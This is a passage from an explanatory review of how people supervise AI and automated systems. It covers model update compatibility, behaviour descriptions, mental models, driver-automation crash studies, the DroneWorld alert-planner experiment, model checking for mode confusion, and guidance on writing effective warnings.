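| Old model right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Old model wrong | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

Compatibility is 70/80, or 87.5%. Suppose a user has learned exactly which cases the old model gets right, accepts its answers in those 80 cases, and works out the other 20 correctly without it. Together, the user and the old model get all 100 right. If nobody tells the user about the update, the user still accepts the model's answers in the same 80 cases, and 10 of those answers are now wrong. The model's own score has risen from 80 to 88, but the combined score has fallen from 100 to 90.

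With the payments from the Marvin game, the user's earnings per 100 cases would at first fall from 320 cents to 120. Learning the new boundary perfectly would raise them to 352. The update is therefore worth having eventually, but the user would gain at most 32 cents per 100 cases after an initial loss of 200.

The score doesn't measure whether the new errors have anything in common. If all ten new errors were on blue circles, they would be easy to announce and avoid. If they were scattered at random, the score would still be 87.5%, but the user would be in much the same position as the workers who hardly learned at all. The score also weights trivial and dangerous errors equally.

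Developers can train the new model with an added penalty for errors on cases the old model got right. This may make the new model less accurate overall, though Bansal and colleagues argue that a small loss in accuracy can often bring a larger gain for the team.

### Telling people where the system fails

If developers already know where a system fails, they can tell users directly. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested this in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, using behaviour descriptions, which are short statements about groups of cases. Some stated how often the model was right for "this type of instance", and others stated how often it confused two classes.

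The experiment divided 225 people among three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, one group worked without an AI, another saw an AI's answers, and a third saw both the answers and descriptions of the AI's behaviour. Everyone judged 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only two of five items of one difficult type and one of five of another. The descriptions appeared beside items of these two types, such as reviews with more than three exclamation marks.

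| Task | Overall accuracy with descriptions | Accuracy on the weak groups |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | Higher than without AI, but lower than the AI's own | No clear difference |
| Satellite images | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Birds | Higher than without AI, and higher than the AI's own | For two similar woodpeckers, higher than with the AI's answers alone |

The description helped most clearly in the woodpecker task. People could tell the two species apart without help but did worse when they saw the AI's answers, much as misleading predictions harmed the judgement of nursing students. With the description, they relied on their own judgement again. On satellite images, people were already about 90% accurate without AI, so they had little to gain.

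For fake reviews, the descriptions made no clear difference in the weak groups. This is more surprising, because there are only two possible answers. When the AI is right one time in five, a person who always chooses the opposite will be right four times in five. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that the descriptions didn't make it clear enough what to do. People who worked alone were right only 56% of the time, so participants had little judgement of their own to fall back on. An instruction to choose the opposite answer might have helped them more than an accuracy figure.

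Cabrera and colleagues also conclude that the descriptions made people rely more on the AI for ordinary items, perhaps because people took the absence of a description as a sign that an answer was safe. The evidence for this is weaker. Both groups with AI did better on ordinary items than the group without it, but the study found no significant difference between the two AI groups on those items. It also found no significant difference between them in overall accuracy for any task.

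The researchers told participants that the AI was 90% accurate, but it was only 73% accurate on the 30 items they saw. The researchers argue that this did not affect the comparison, because both groups heard the same figure. But only one group also received accurate figures for the weak cases, so the descriptions may have helped partly by correcting a misleading claim. The descriptions might help less when users already know the true overall accuracy.

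### Generalising from a few answers

Developers of a language model cannot list every kind of question it might get wrong, so a user has to guess from the few answers they have seen where else it will succeed. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples of people making such guesses, across 79 tasks. After seeing whether a model got one question right, people judged whether it would get another right.

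People's guesses about the models' performance followed patterns that an algorithm could learn to predict, but the models' actual performance did not always follow those patterns. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people chose to use them for.

This can happen because a strong model's successes encourage people to use it more widely. Suppose a weak model makes obvious mistakes, so people trust it on only 10 questions, and it gets nine right. A stronger model impresses them, so they trust it on 100 questions, and it gets 75 right. With the payments from the Marvin game, people would earn 20 cents using the weak model and lose a dollar using the stronger one. Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4, but the same problem can arise whenever people's trust grows faster than a model's reliability.

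### Explaining how the system works

Another approach is to explain how a system works and hope that users will infer when it fails. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use one, meant to give them a functional mental model. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how the assistant produced its suggestions, meant to give them a structural one.

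Participants then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a job. Whenever they pressed the Tab key, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue. The researchers had put a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

The researchers expected people who had seen the longer video to catch more mistakes. In a pilot with eight people, 11% of the suggestions this group accepted contained errors, compared with 22% in the other group. In the main study, however, people who had seen the longer video accepted more faulty suggestions per word, and Grammarly, a program that checks writing, found more errors per word in their letters. The letters were otherwise about equally good, and the two groups requested, accepted and edited suggestions at similar rates.

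Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system may have made people trust it too much. The longer video also explained that the assistant filtered its suggestions before showing them. Viewers could have thought this filter checked the text for quality, though the study did not test that.

The reversal is not strong evidence that explanations do harm. Native English speakers made up 67% of the group with the shorter video and 42% of the other, which could have affected the number of grammar mistakes. The researchers found no significant effect of native language on accepting faulty suggestions, but a study of this size could easily miss one. The analysis of accepted suggestions was also exploratory.

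A more secure conclusion is that learning how a system works does not necessarily teach people where it fails. In this experiment, the researchers chose at random which suggestions to corrupt, so there was no error boundary to learn, and participants could protect themselves only by reading each suggestion carefully. Most participants noticed that the assistant made mistakes, but some of those mistakes still ended up in the letters.

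### What counts as a correct mental model

Rismani and colleagues asked people three quiz questions about how the assistant worked, and those who had seen the longer video scored higher. Bansal and colleagues measured when workers overrode Marvin. A person could do well on one measure and badly on the other, so the results do not directly contradict each other.

People's choices also don't reliably show what they believe. In the Marvin game, a worker who thought Marvin was right about small circles 75% of the time should still have overridden it, because accepting pays off only above 80%. An observer could wrongly conclude that the worker expected Marvin to fail. Asking "Will Marvin get this one right?" before each decision would measure the belief separately from the effect of the payments, though the question might make people more attentive than usual.

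Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 studies that tried to identify people's mental models of AI systems. Some evaluated people's understanding of a particular system, while others explored what people believe about AI in general. They found that the type of system and the habits of each research community influenced the choice of method more than theory did. They also found studies that described mental models through analogies or human qualities, which the usual division into functional and structural models does not cover.

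A workshop proposal on the problem, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, lists methods that include interviews, thinking aloud, prediction tests, drawing and card sorting. It also gives the example of a programmer who thinks a coding agent cannot read files listed in `.gitignore`, which tells version-control software which files to leave out. If the programmer is wrong, the agent could send confidential data to another company. A general measure could easily miss this belief, because someone who understands language models well might still hold it. A test therefore has to cover the particular action that could cause harm.

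### Onboarding and notices of updates

*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes that before someone uses an AI system, their mental model of it comes mostly from prior beliefs. Onboarding therefore has to correct particular expectations as well as supply facts. The Marvin game suggests that practice cases with immediate feedback could do this, if they include cases just outside the boundary. A new user who sees Marvin fail on small red circles should also see it fail on small blue ones and succeed on large red ones. Otherwise they may learn the wrong rule and need dozens of real cases to correct it.

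Trainers can then ask users to predict whether the system will get new cases right. This would test users' readiness to supervise better than a quiz on how the system works. If users still cannot predict the errors after practice, the boundary may be too complicated or too random to teach, and they will need another way to check each answer.

One session at the start is not enough, because users' mental models keep changing. For example, a user may become more confident after a run of correct answers. *Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) proposes a framework for how these changes happen and criticises earlier research for treating decision-makers as static recipients of AI recommendations.

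An update notice that mentions only improved accuracy could make matters worse. In the example above, "accuracy has risen from 80% to 88%" is true, but it encourages users to accept the ten new errors. To write a more useful notice, the developer would run both versions on the same cases and look for what the new errors share. The developer could then tell users which answers to start checking, and which of the 18 corrected cases they can stop checking. For a language model, the test cases will cover only a small part of what people ask, so the developer can't promise that everything else is unchanged. If the new errors share nothing obvious, the developer could keep the old version available, or ask users to check a sample of the answers they would normally accept until they have learned how the new version behaves.

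## Experiments on what a warning should say and when

Onboarding and update notices can correct a mental model before a system fails, but a warning has to work in the few seconds when the failure matters. Many warnings only tell people to pay attention, and a test-track study at Volvo Cars found that people can pay attention and still crash.

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments with 106 drivers. In two of them, 76 drivers supervised a car that seemed to drive itself very reliably, but a safety driver in the back seat was secretly driving it. According to *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), the test car followed another car for half an hour at up to 70 km/h. The lead car then suddenly changed lanes, revealing a garbage bag or a balloon car about 60 metres ahead. The test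 car neither braked nor warned the driver.

All 76 drivers had been told that the car might not handle objects in the lane, 60 in classroom training and 16 in written instructions. Drivers who looked away too long or too often saw a message such as "Keep eyes on road", followed by stronger reminders if they ignored it. Thirty of the drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) still hit the object while looking at it. The crash rate was similar whether or not drivers had to hold the wheel, and some crashed without ever touching the wheel. Afterwards, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act, and 77% had realised too late, or not at all, that they needed to act.

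Drivers gave these answers after the crash, when saying they had expected the car to brake was also a convenient excuse. Everyone received the attention reminders, so the study can't show how many would have crashed without them. Attention also mattered to some extent, since 70% of those who crashed had paid little attention to the road during the preceding half hour. But another reminder to look ahead won't help a driver who is already looking straight at an obstacle and does nothing.

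Waiting to see what the car does is reasonable for someone who expects it to act. A car braking hard from 70 km/h needs about 24 metres to stop, so these drivers had just under two seconds to start braking if they were to stop in time. Their training had given them a general fact about the car, but they still had to recognise that it applied to the bag in front of them. Victor and colleagues conclude that designers should either not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the car needs the driver to be active.

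### What the car is doing, and why

Koo and colleagues (2015), in *Why Did My Car Just Do That?*, tested different messages in a driving simulator with a car that could brake by itself. Some drivers heard what the car was doing ("The car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), some heard both, and some heard neither. Drivers who heard only the action drove poorly. Drivers preferred hearing only the reason, and drove better with it. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings.

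A driver can already feel the car braking, so a message about the action adds little. A message about the reason directs the driver's attention to something outside the car that they can check. But these messages explained actions the car was taking. The drivers in Victor's study needed to know that the car was not going to act, and a car that has not detected an obstacle has no action to explain.

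Takeover requests, which tell the driver to resume control, often leave out the reason. In interviews reported in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one driver described forgetting to nudge the steering wheel, which made the car beep and switch itself off: "It just tells you to take over." The same message could mean that the driver had been inattentive or that the car could not handle the road, and the driver should respond differently in each case.

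Adding a reason to a warning takes time, though. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, a simulator study of partly automated cars that malfunctioned in a curve, found that drivers were generally poor at noticing the malfunction by themselves. It recommends warning them at least 1.74 seconds before the curve, the upper limit it found for steering reaction times. A warning that late leaves no time to work out what the message means. The researchers also surveyed accident analysts, and 86% thought that drivers would need extra time after a warning message.

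A full spoken alert can easily last longer than 1.74 seconds. In such an emergency, the warning has to be a tone or a single word, and any explanation has to come earlier or appear on a display the driver already understands.

### Showing limits and likelihoods

One way to give the explanation earlier is to show continuously how close the system is to its limits. Seppelt and Lee (2007), in *Making Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC) Limits Visible*, tested this in a simulator. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the car ahead, but its braking force is limited. Their display combined the distance, the closing speed and the time to collision into a shape that changed with them. In traffic, drivers with the display were more likely to switch the system off before it reached its limit. They also braked faster and more consistently when the car ahead braked too hard for the system to handle.

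The display worked because the system could measure how far it was from its braking limit. It cannot show a limit that the system does not measure, such as its sensors' failure to register a bag. Drivers could then take the reassuring shape to mean the road ahead was clear, as Tesla drivers could with a normal display when the cameras were obscured.

*Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive User Interfaces* (Helldin and colleagues, 2013) tested a more general display, which showed how confident a simulated car was that it could keep driving itself in snow. Compared with drivers who didn't have the display, those who did trusted the car less but spent more time looking away from the road, and they took over faster when they needed to. This is a good result if the displayed confidence is accurate, but if it stays high while the car is failing, the display will have encouraged drivers to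 look away when they should be watching the road.

An alarm can also show how likely a fault is. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988), in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, had people track a target while judging whether a set of numbers came from a signal or noise. An automatic monitor gave them graded alerts by colour or synthetic speech. The grades helped people divide their attention between the two tasks and did not necessarily add to their workload.

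The earlier example of an alarm that caught 90% of faults but was right only 15% of the time shows what grading can do. Suppose that it now gives a strong alarm above the higher threshold, where false alarms fall from 5% to 1%, and a weak alarm between the two thresholds. On the same assumptions as before, 10,000 occasions look like this:

| | Alarms | Real faults | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
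| One kind of alarm | 585 | 90 | 15% |
| Strong alarm | 172 | 73 | 42% |
| Weak alarm | 413 | 17 | 4% |

Grading the alarms doesn't improve the detector, but it shows operators whether the evidence for a fault is strong or weak. They can respond to a strong alarm at once and leave a weak one until there is a pause. But if they learn to ignore weak alarms altogether, they will miss 17 of the 90 faults that the detector caught. Grading therefore helps most when a weak alarm can wait, and less when a driver has only two seconds to act.

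### DroneWorld: leaving out what people already know

A warning can also be shorter if the listener already knows part of it. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) tested this in *Must AI Spell It Out?* with 114 people recruited online. Participants monitored four simulated delivery drones on a grid of 24 changing numbers, such as battery level and altitude, and clicked on any value that became critical. Critical values did not light up or change colour. Each scene lasted about 17 seconds and contained three or four problems.

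Before each scene, a briefing told participants about some of the problems to come. It covered 26 of 35 problems in ten scenes and 10 of 35 in the other ten. A voice assistant then helped them during the scene. For 56 people, a baseline assistant named each problem in full, in the order the problems arose. For the other 58, a planner took the briefing into account when choosing which problems to mention, when, and in how much detail.

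The planner can say "battery low" without naming a drone because it has a model of how a listener will interpret the message:

$$L(p \mid u) \propto S(u \mid p)\,P(p)$$

Here $u$ is the message and $p$ is a problem it could refer to. $P(p)$ is how strongly the listener expected that problem beforehand, and $S(u \mid p)$ is how likely a speaker is to use those words for it. $L(p \mid u)$ is the probability that the listener takes the message to mean $p$.

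Suppose that a speaker would be equally likely to say "battery low" about any of the four drones. A participant who has heard in the briefing that drone 3's battery will fail might put 85% on drone 3 and 5% on each of the others. Hearing the warning doesn't change those percentages, so the participant looks at drone 3 first. Someone who has heard nothing about batteries has only a one in four chance of picking the right drone, so the planner should name the drone in that person's warning.

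The assistants could give only one alert at a time, and each scene had seven steps of 2.25 seconds. A full alert took three steps, a short alert took two, and a beep took one, so the baseline could give at most two full alerts per scene.

| | Baseline | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Problems detected, all scenes | 78.5% | 85.8% |
| Problems detected, fuller briefing | 82.4% | 85.7% |
| Problems detected, sparse briefing | 74.5% | 86.0% |
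| Alerts given for problems the briefing left out | 38.3% | 94.1% |
| Scenes in which participants rated the assistant helpful | 83.8% | 92.9% |

The overall gain and the gain with the sparse briefing are unlikely to be due to chance, but the gain with the fuller briefing could be. Participants with the planner were better at distinguishing real problems from harmless values, rather than just clicking on more things.

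They also understood the short alerts. By the end of the scene, they had found a problem that the alert could refer to in 95.3% of cases, compared with 97.9% for full alerts. Measured from the start of the alert, they found it about half a second sooner with short alerts, because the speaking time saved was greater than the thinking time added.

Participants' first click after a short alert was correct 92.7% of the time, compared with 29% for someone choosing by the words alone. This comparison overstates the role of the briefing, since participants could also read the numbers. "Battery low" narrowed the search from 24 values to four, and one look could reveal which was critical. Participants were also more likely to click first on a value they had already expected to become critical, even after accounting for the number on the screen, which is better evidence that they used what they knew.

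After each scene, participants marked which values they believed had been critical. The planner's group was no more accurate overall than the baseline's. One participant said that each problem "was forgotten as the next came up", and the researchers can't tell whether people had forgotten the situation or never fully understood it. The click may be all that matters when a delivery drone is in trouble, but someone handing over to the next shift also needs to understand and remember what happened.

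### What made the difference

The planner changed the selection, timing and length of alerts together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. But the published alert schedules strongly suggest that selection mattered. In seven of the ten scenes with a sparse briefing, the planner used no short alerts. Each assistant gave two full alerts in those scenes, apart from beeps, and the assistants differed in which problems they named. In one scene, three problems arose at once, and the briefing had already covered one of them, the wind speed. The baseline used one of its two alerts for the wind speed, while the planner used both for the problems that the briefing had left out.

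Most of the short alerts came in the scenes with a fuller briefing, where the gain was small and uncertain. This suggests that choosing the right problems to raise mattered more than saying less about them. The evidence is not conclusive, because the three sparse-briefing scenes with short alerts may have contributed a large part of the gain. Testing a third assistant that gave full-length alerts but put unbriefed problems first would settle the question, and that assistant would be much simpler to build.

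The planner had another advantage. It came from an earlier simulation study, Das, Duff and colleagues (2025), in *Planning Ahead with RSA*, whose model has perfect knowledge of what the user knows and of what will happen next. Das, Demberg and Feit used the planner unchanged. One of the sparse-briefing scenes shows why knowing the future helps:

| Step | New problem | Planner | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
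| 1 | Drone 1 wind speed (not briefed) | Full alert, steps 1–3 | Full alert, steps 1–3 |
| 3 | Drone 1 altitude (briefed) | | |
| 4 | | Beep | Full alert for altitude, steps 4–6 |
| 5 | Drone 2 wind speed (not briefed) | Full alert, steps 5–7 | |
| 7 | | | Beep |

If the planner had said even "altitude" at step 4, it would not have had time for a full alert about drone 2. A real system at step 4 would not know that drone 2 was about to have a problem. Across the experiment, the planner gave alerts for 83% of the problems that arose in the fourth and fifth steps, and the baseline gave alerts for none of them. Some of that gap comes from the planner knowing about problems in advance, which no deployed system would.

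The study's design also partly caused the shortage of speaking time. A screen could highlight four problems at once. Das and colleagues left out such highlighting so that they could study how people understood the words, but an operator with a good visual display might gain much less from the planner.

The earlier simulation, which ran 800 trials without human participants, had predicted that the planner would help well-informed users most because they could fill in what a short message left out. When real people used the planner, it helped the least informed most.

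### When the planner overestimates what someone knows

In DroneWorld, the briefing determined what participants knew, so the planner did not have to work it out. The researchers prepared one sequence of alerts for each scene, and everyone in the planner's group heard it. The alerts did not change if a participant forgot the briefing.

The planner's calculation shows why a mistake about this would matter. Let $b$ be the probability that the user already assigns to the true value, and $a$ the attention that an alert draws to it, from 0 to 1. In the 2025 model, the alert changes the user's belief as follows:

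$$b_{\text{after}} = a + (1-a)\,b_{\text{before}}, \qquad \text{gain} = a\,(1-b_{\text{before}})$$

Suppose the planner sets $b_{\text{before}}$ to 0.9 because the user saw a briefing, but the user has forgotten it and the true value is 0.1. The planner then calculates that an alert would gain $0.1a$ when it would really gain $0.9a$, a ninefold underestimate. It may therefore delay the alert, shorten it until the user can't interpret it, or omit it and use the time for something else. If it omits the alert, the user has no way of knowing that one is missing.

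Underestimating what the user knows does less damage than overestimating it, because the user only hears something familiar. The extra explanation can still do harm if it delays another alert, as it did for the baseline. But a short alert that the user can't interpret also uses up time, so when a planner is uncertain what the user knows, there is usually good reason to name the problem in full.

Participants sometimes forgot the briefing even in the experiment. Their ratings just before each scene indicated that they remembered it in 93.6% of trials with a sparse briefing and 88.0% with a fuller one. The planner still did better overall, so it can tolerate some forgetting. But participants had heard the briefing moments earlier, and they could recover from a vague alert by reading the numbers. An operator six hours into a shift may remember less, and many displays do not show the information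 needed to make up for a vague alert.

A deployed planner would have to infer what people know from their behaviour. Das and colleagues suggest using eye tracking for this in their simulation paper. But in Victor's experiment, the 21 drivers who crashed were looking at the obstacle, so a system that took their gaze as evidence that they understood the danger could have left out the alert they needed. People who look at an object have probably seen it, but their gaze doesn't show what they expect the car to do about it.

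Some participants also disliked having to complete the message. One wrote that "only partly providing an answer slowed me down," though another enjoyed working out the answers. On average, the planner's group found the task no more demanding or frustrating. They agreed more strongly that the assistant had told them what they needed to know, but that difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions the researchers asked.

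### Watching the alerts instead of the robots

DroneWorld left open whether people who act on alerts lose track of everything else. *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) studied this with 21 people, mostly students, who supervised three or six simulated robots. Every five seconds, a robot began to drift off its planned path. After six seconds it either corrected itself or stopped. Participants earned points by steering robots back, using a map with a list of the robots beside it. In half of the sessions, a warning icon appeared in the list as soon as a robot drifted.

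The icons helped. With six robots, the median number that stopped completely was two without warnings and none with them. Participants also reacted faster with warnings, by about two seconds with six robots and about one second with three.

More than half of the participants said that when warnings were available, they used the map mainly to steer robots back rather than to monitor them. One reported losing sight of the other robots while dealing with each warning. Bahodi and colleagues conclude that alerts can make people fixate on the list and lose their overview. They recommend interfaces that encourage people to keep looking at the whole situation.

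The evidence for fixation comes from what participants said, since the researchers did not track their eyes or test what they knew about the other robots. Watching the list was also a sensible strategy, because the warnings covered every drifting robot and someone who ignored the map until an icon appeared missed nothing that affected the score.

Relying on the icons would be dangerous if a robot failed without a warning, because people who had stopped watching the map would probably notice the failure late. The study included no such failure. The researchers could have measured the delay directly by adding a few drifting robots with no icon.

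Several participants suggested putting the warnings on the map itself. People would then see each alert in its surroundings and might notice a drifting robot that had not triggered an alert. Bahodi and colleagues did not test this, but it seems better than making the warnings less prominent, which would lose some of the improvement in reaction time.

### How time changes the answer

When people have time, more context before an answer can help. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) reports two studies of 90 participants each. Participants decided whether to land a probe on Mars, with advice from an AI and no time limit. Some first saw the satellite positions, the weather and the entry angle, and judged whether conditions were safe. Others went straight to charts of the proposed landing. Everyone recorded a decision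 before seeing the AI's recommendation, and could then change it.

In the second study, the AI was right only 60% of the time and failed under one condition that participants did not know about. People who had seen the context first made better decisions before and after the AI's advice, and were better at recognising where it failed. They also had more information than the others, including the AI's assessment of the conditions, which was always correct, so the benefit may come from the extra facts as much as from their order.

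In both this study and DroneWorld, people did better with information they did not already have, although the two results seem to support opposite recommendations. Koo's drivers also benefited from hearing the reason for braking, which they could not feel, and the sparse-briefing scenes favoured an assistant that named unfamiliar problems. An alert that repeats what the supervisor already knows wastes time in a fast task and, as the sepsis alerts showed, can look like new evidence in a slow one.

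The best length and level of detail for a warning depend on how much time the recipient has. A mission planner can study three screens of context, and an operator with a few minutes can rank weak and strong alarms. A DroneWorld participant had time for two full sentences in a scene. A driver with 1.74 seconds has time for none of this, and must know beforehand what the sound means and what to do.

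More time would not necessarily have helped Victor's drivers avoid the obstacle, because they could see it and were waiting for the car to stop. They needed to know, while they still had room to react, that the car would not stop.

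## How to find mismatches before deployment and design the warnings

Victor's drivers crashed because they expected the car to brake. A designer could discover that expectation before selling such a car, by asking drivers what the car would do about a bag in the road. More generally, a designer can look for mismatches in five steps:

1. Describe the system's states and what its self-checks can detect.
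2. Find out what operators expect the system to do.
3. Compare the two, and list the differences that would lead an operator to do the wrong thing.
4. Write a warning for each of those differences, or change the system so that it doesn't need one.
5. Test the result with operators while the system is failing.

### Describing the system

Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to AI. Leveson treats both software and people as controllers of a process, such as a car moving along a road. A process model sets out what a controller needs in order to keep the process safe:

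- a goal, including the safety limits it must respect
- actions that can change the state of the process
- observations that reveal that state
- a model of how the process behaves

A person who supervises software also needs a model of the software. Leveson found that accidents often happen when a controller's model does not match the process. The controller may then take an unsafe action, fail to take a necessary one, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or too late.

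Consider an invented driver-assistance system with four states:

| State | What the car does | What the driver must do | Icon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Steers, and brakes for traffic | Watch the road | Green |
| Degraded | Steers, but may not brake for stopped vehicles | Slow down and be ready to brake | Green |
| Handing over | Steers for four more seconds, but no longer brakes | Take the wheel and pedals | Green, with a chime |
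| Off | Nothing | Drive | Grey |

The designer should also record how the software detects each state. Here, a camera self-check puts the car into the degraded state when it detects fog or dirt, and the handover begins when the software loses the lane markings. If thin fog limits the cameras without triggering the self-check, the car is degraded, but the software still treats it as normal.

The description should include the people whom the system affects. Dobbe discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities using a risk classification system wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. He argues that a proper process model would have included the effects of a false accusation on a family, and so would have led to safeguards such as a way to contest the decision.

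### Finding out what operators expect

Prediction questions are more useful for finding mismatches than training materials or interviews, because designers can compare the answers directly with the system's behaviour. Training materials show what the designer wants operators to believe, and interviews show what particular people say they believe. To ask prediction questions, a researcher can pause a simulator during fog and ask a driver what the car is doing, what it will do next and what the driver would do.

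The researcher should include experienced operators. Dobbe notes that operators often depart from written procedures for good reasons, such as lack of time or having found a better way to work. A designer who relies on the manual could therefore compare the system with a way of working that nobody uses.

Operators will also differ from each other. If some drivers think the car slows down in fog and others have never heard of the degraded state, the designer should check both beliefs separately, because an average of the two would not describe any driver.

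Suppose most drivers in the example know only "on" and "off". They think green means the car steers and brakes, grey means they must drive, and the button switches between the two. When they hear a chime, they assume the car has switched itself off.

### Comparing the two descriptions

A computer can do part of the comparison. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) describes both the system and the mental model as state machines, which are lists of states and the events that lead from one to another. A program called a model checker then tries every possible sequence of events on both and reports any sequence after which they disagree.

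Rushby tested the method on an incident from a NASA simulator study of 22 airline crews. One crew was climbing to 5,000 feet and had set the autopilot to level off there. As the aircraft approached that altitude, the autopilot began to level off and disarmed the setting that limited the climb. The captain then adjusted the climb rate, which put the autopilot back into a climbing mode with no altitude limit.

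| Event | Autopilot | Pilot's assumed mental model |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sets the altitude limit | Will level off | Will level off |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling off, limit disarmed | Will level off |
| Pilot changes the climb rate | Climbs without a limit | Will level off |

As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. Rushby's program found this sequence in 0.24 seconds.

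The program also helped check repairs. Two other researchers had suggested keeping the limit armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. The program found that pressing the "altitude hold" button during the climb would then cancel the limit, which the pilot would not expect. Rushby fixed this, and the program found a third surprise. If the pilot cancelled the limit while the aircraft was levelling off, the aircraft would level off anyway. After one more change, the two descriptions agreed in every case.

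However, Rushby based the mental model on plausible assumptions and did not interview pilots. He says he doesn't know whether his description matches the real autopilot. The incident was already known, so the study shows that the method can find a real kind of surprise, but not how many it would find in a new design. He recommends using the method alongside simulator tests, which involve real pilots but can cover only a small fraction of the possible sequences. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) later combined model checking with computer simulation to look for such problems early in design.

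Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann extended the comparison to the display in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002). They look for three faults:

- The display allows mode confusion.
- The operator can trigger a change that the mental model does not include.
- The mental model includes a change that the system will not make.

The driver-assistance example has at least two of these faults. In fog, the car enters the degraded state while the driver still believes it is "on", so the driver doesn't slow down. The other fault occurs if pressing the button during a handover switches the system off immediately. When the car loses the lane markings and chimes, the driver assumes the system has switched itself off and presses the button to turn it back on. The icon turns grey, but the driver has no reason to check it, so nobody is steering.

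The designer could make the car ignore the button during a handover, but would then have to repeat the comparison, because a driver who pressed the button to take full control would now find the car still steering.

Model checking works best for modes, which designers can list. It can't find the error boundary of a neural network, because nobody can list all the images that the network gets wrong. For those errors, designers still need to test whether people can predict when the system will fail, as in the Marvin game.

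### Which states an operator must tell apart

Operators don't need to know every state of a system. If two states require different actions, however, the operator must be able to tell them apart in time to act:

$$a(s) \neq a(s') \;\Rightarrow\; o(s) \neq o(s')$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are two states, $a(s)$ is the action the operator must take, and $o(s)$ is everything the operator can perceive or remember in that state.

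In the example, "handing over" and "off" both require the driver to drive, so the same signal could be used for both. The driver only needs to know whether to watch the road, slow down, or drive. The green icon fails because it appears in all three cases.

*A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (Moses and Shamo, 2013) gives the logical basis for this condition. An operator can know that something is true only if it is true in every situation that fits what the operator can perceive. In the paper's example, a designer saves money by giving an aircraft a single "wheels up" light. When the light is off, the wheels may be locked down or still moving. Landing is safe only if they are locked, and no training or careful reasoning would let the pilot tell from the light whether they are.

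Moses and Shamo apply the same argument to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. In two of those accidents, the operator corrected the treatment settings so quickly that the machine did not register the change. The screen showed the new values, but the machine used the old ones. Since the screen looked the same whether or not the machine had accepted the correction, the operator could not know that the treatment was wrong. Their analysis is formal, and they did not test it with operators.

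A warning also has to arrive in time for the person to act on it. In the altitude incident, the autopilot's display changed when the limit disarmed, but the captain adjusted the climb rate a tenth of a second later. Rushby shows with a model that an indicator light could protect even a forgetful pilot from surprises. But the pilot in the model checks the light before every action, which a real pilot could not have done in a tenth of a second.

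### When no display can help

A display can show only what the system has detected. Let $x(s)$ be all the signals available to the software in state $s$, and let $d$ be the rule that turns those signals into a display. If thin fog produces the same signals as clear weather, then

$$x(\text{clear}) = x(\text{fog}) \;\Rightarrow\; d(x(\text{clear})) = d(x(\text{fog}))$$

The rule $d$ could involve any colour, sound or wording, and the display would still be the same in both conditions. In practice, the self-check will detect only some fog. An amber icon would help in those cases, but the driver would still see green in the fog that the self-check misses.

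The Therac-25 had the same problem. Moses and Shamo propose an indicator that shows whether the machine has processed the operator's changes. But the machine had not detected the changes, so an indicator driven by its existing signals would have shown that it was ready. The designers would first have needed to add a check, such as comparing the values on the screen with those the machine was about to use.

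As with Tesla's cameras, the designer then has to add a different sensor, restrict where people can use the system, or train drivers to slow down in any fog they can see, whatever colour the icon is.

### Writing the warning

Once the system can detect a state, a good warning answers four questions. Here is a vague alert, "Driver assistance degraded. Please pay attention", and what it leaves out:

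| Question | Vague alert | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| What has changed? | Something is "degraded" | Fog |
| What can the system no longer do? | No answer | Brake reliably for stopped traffic |
| What must the person do? | "Pay attention" | Slow to 35 mph |
| How long is there? | No answer | Do it now |

The new alert could be "Slow to 35 now. Fog: car may not brake for stopped traffic." At 35 mph, a driver who can see 60 metres ahead can stop within that distance if they start braking hard within about 2.8 seconds of seeing an obstacle.

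The action comes first so that the driver hears what to do within the first two seconds. The whole alert lasts about five seconds at a normal speaking rate, and a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers about 150 metres in that time. A handover leaves time only for a tone and the words "steer now".

When the system can't estimate how long the driver has, the warning should make this clear, for example with "Steering may stop at any time." The warning should continue until there is valid evidence that the view has cleared. If the self-check stops working, the driver needs a separate message, because silence would be ambiguous, as it was when flight 447's stall warning went silent.

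This four-part template is a reasonable checklist. Experiments support parts of it, such as giving a reason, but the template as a whole is unproven.

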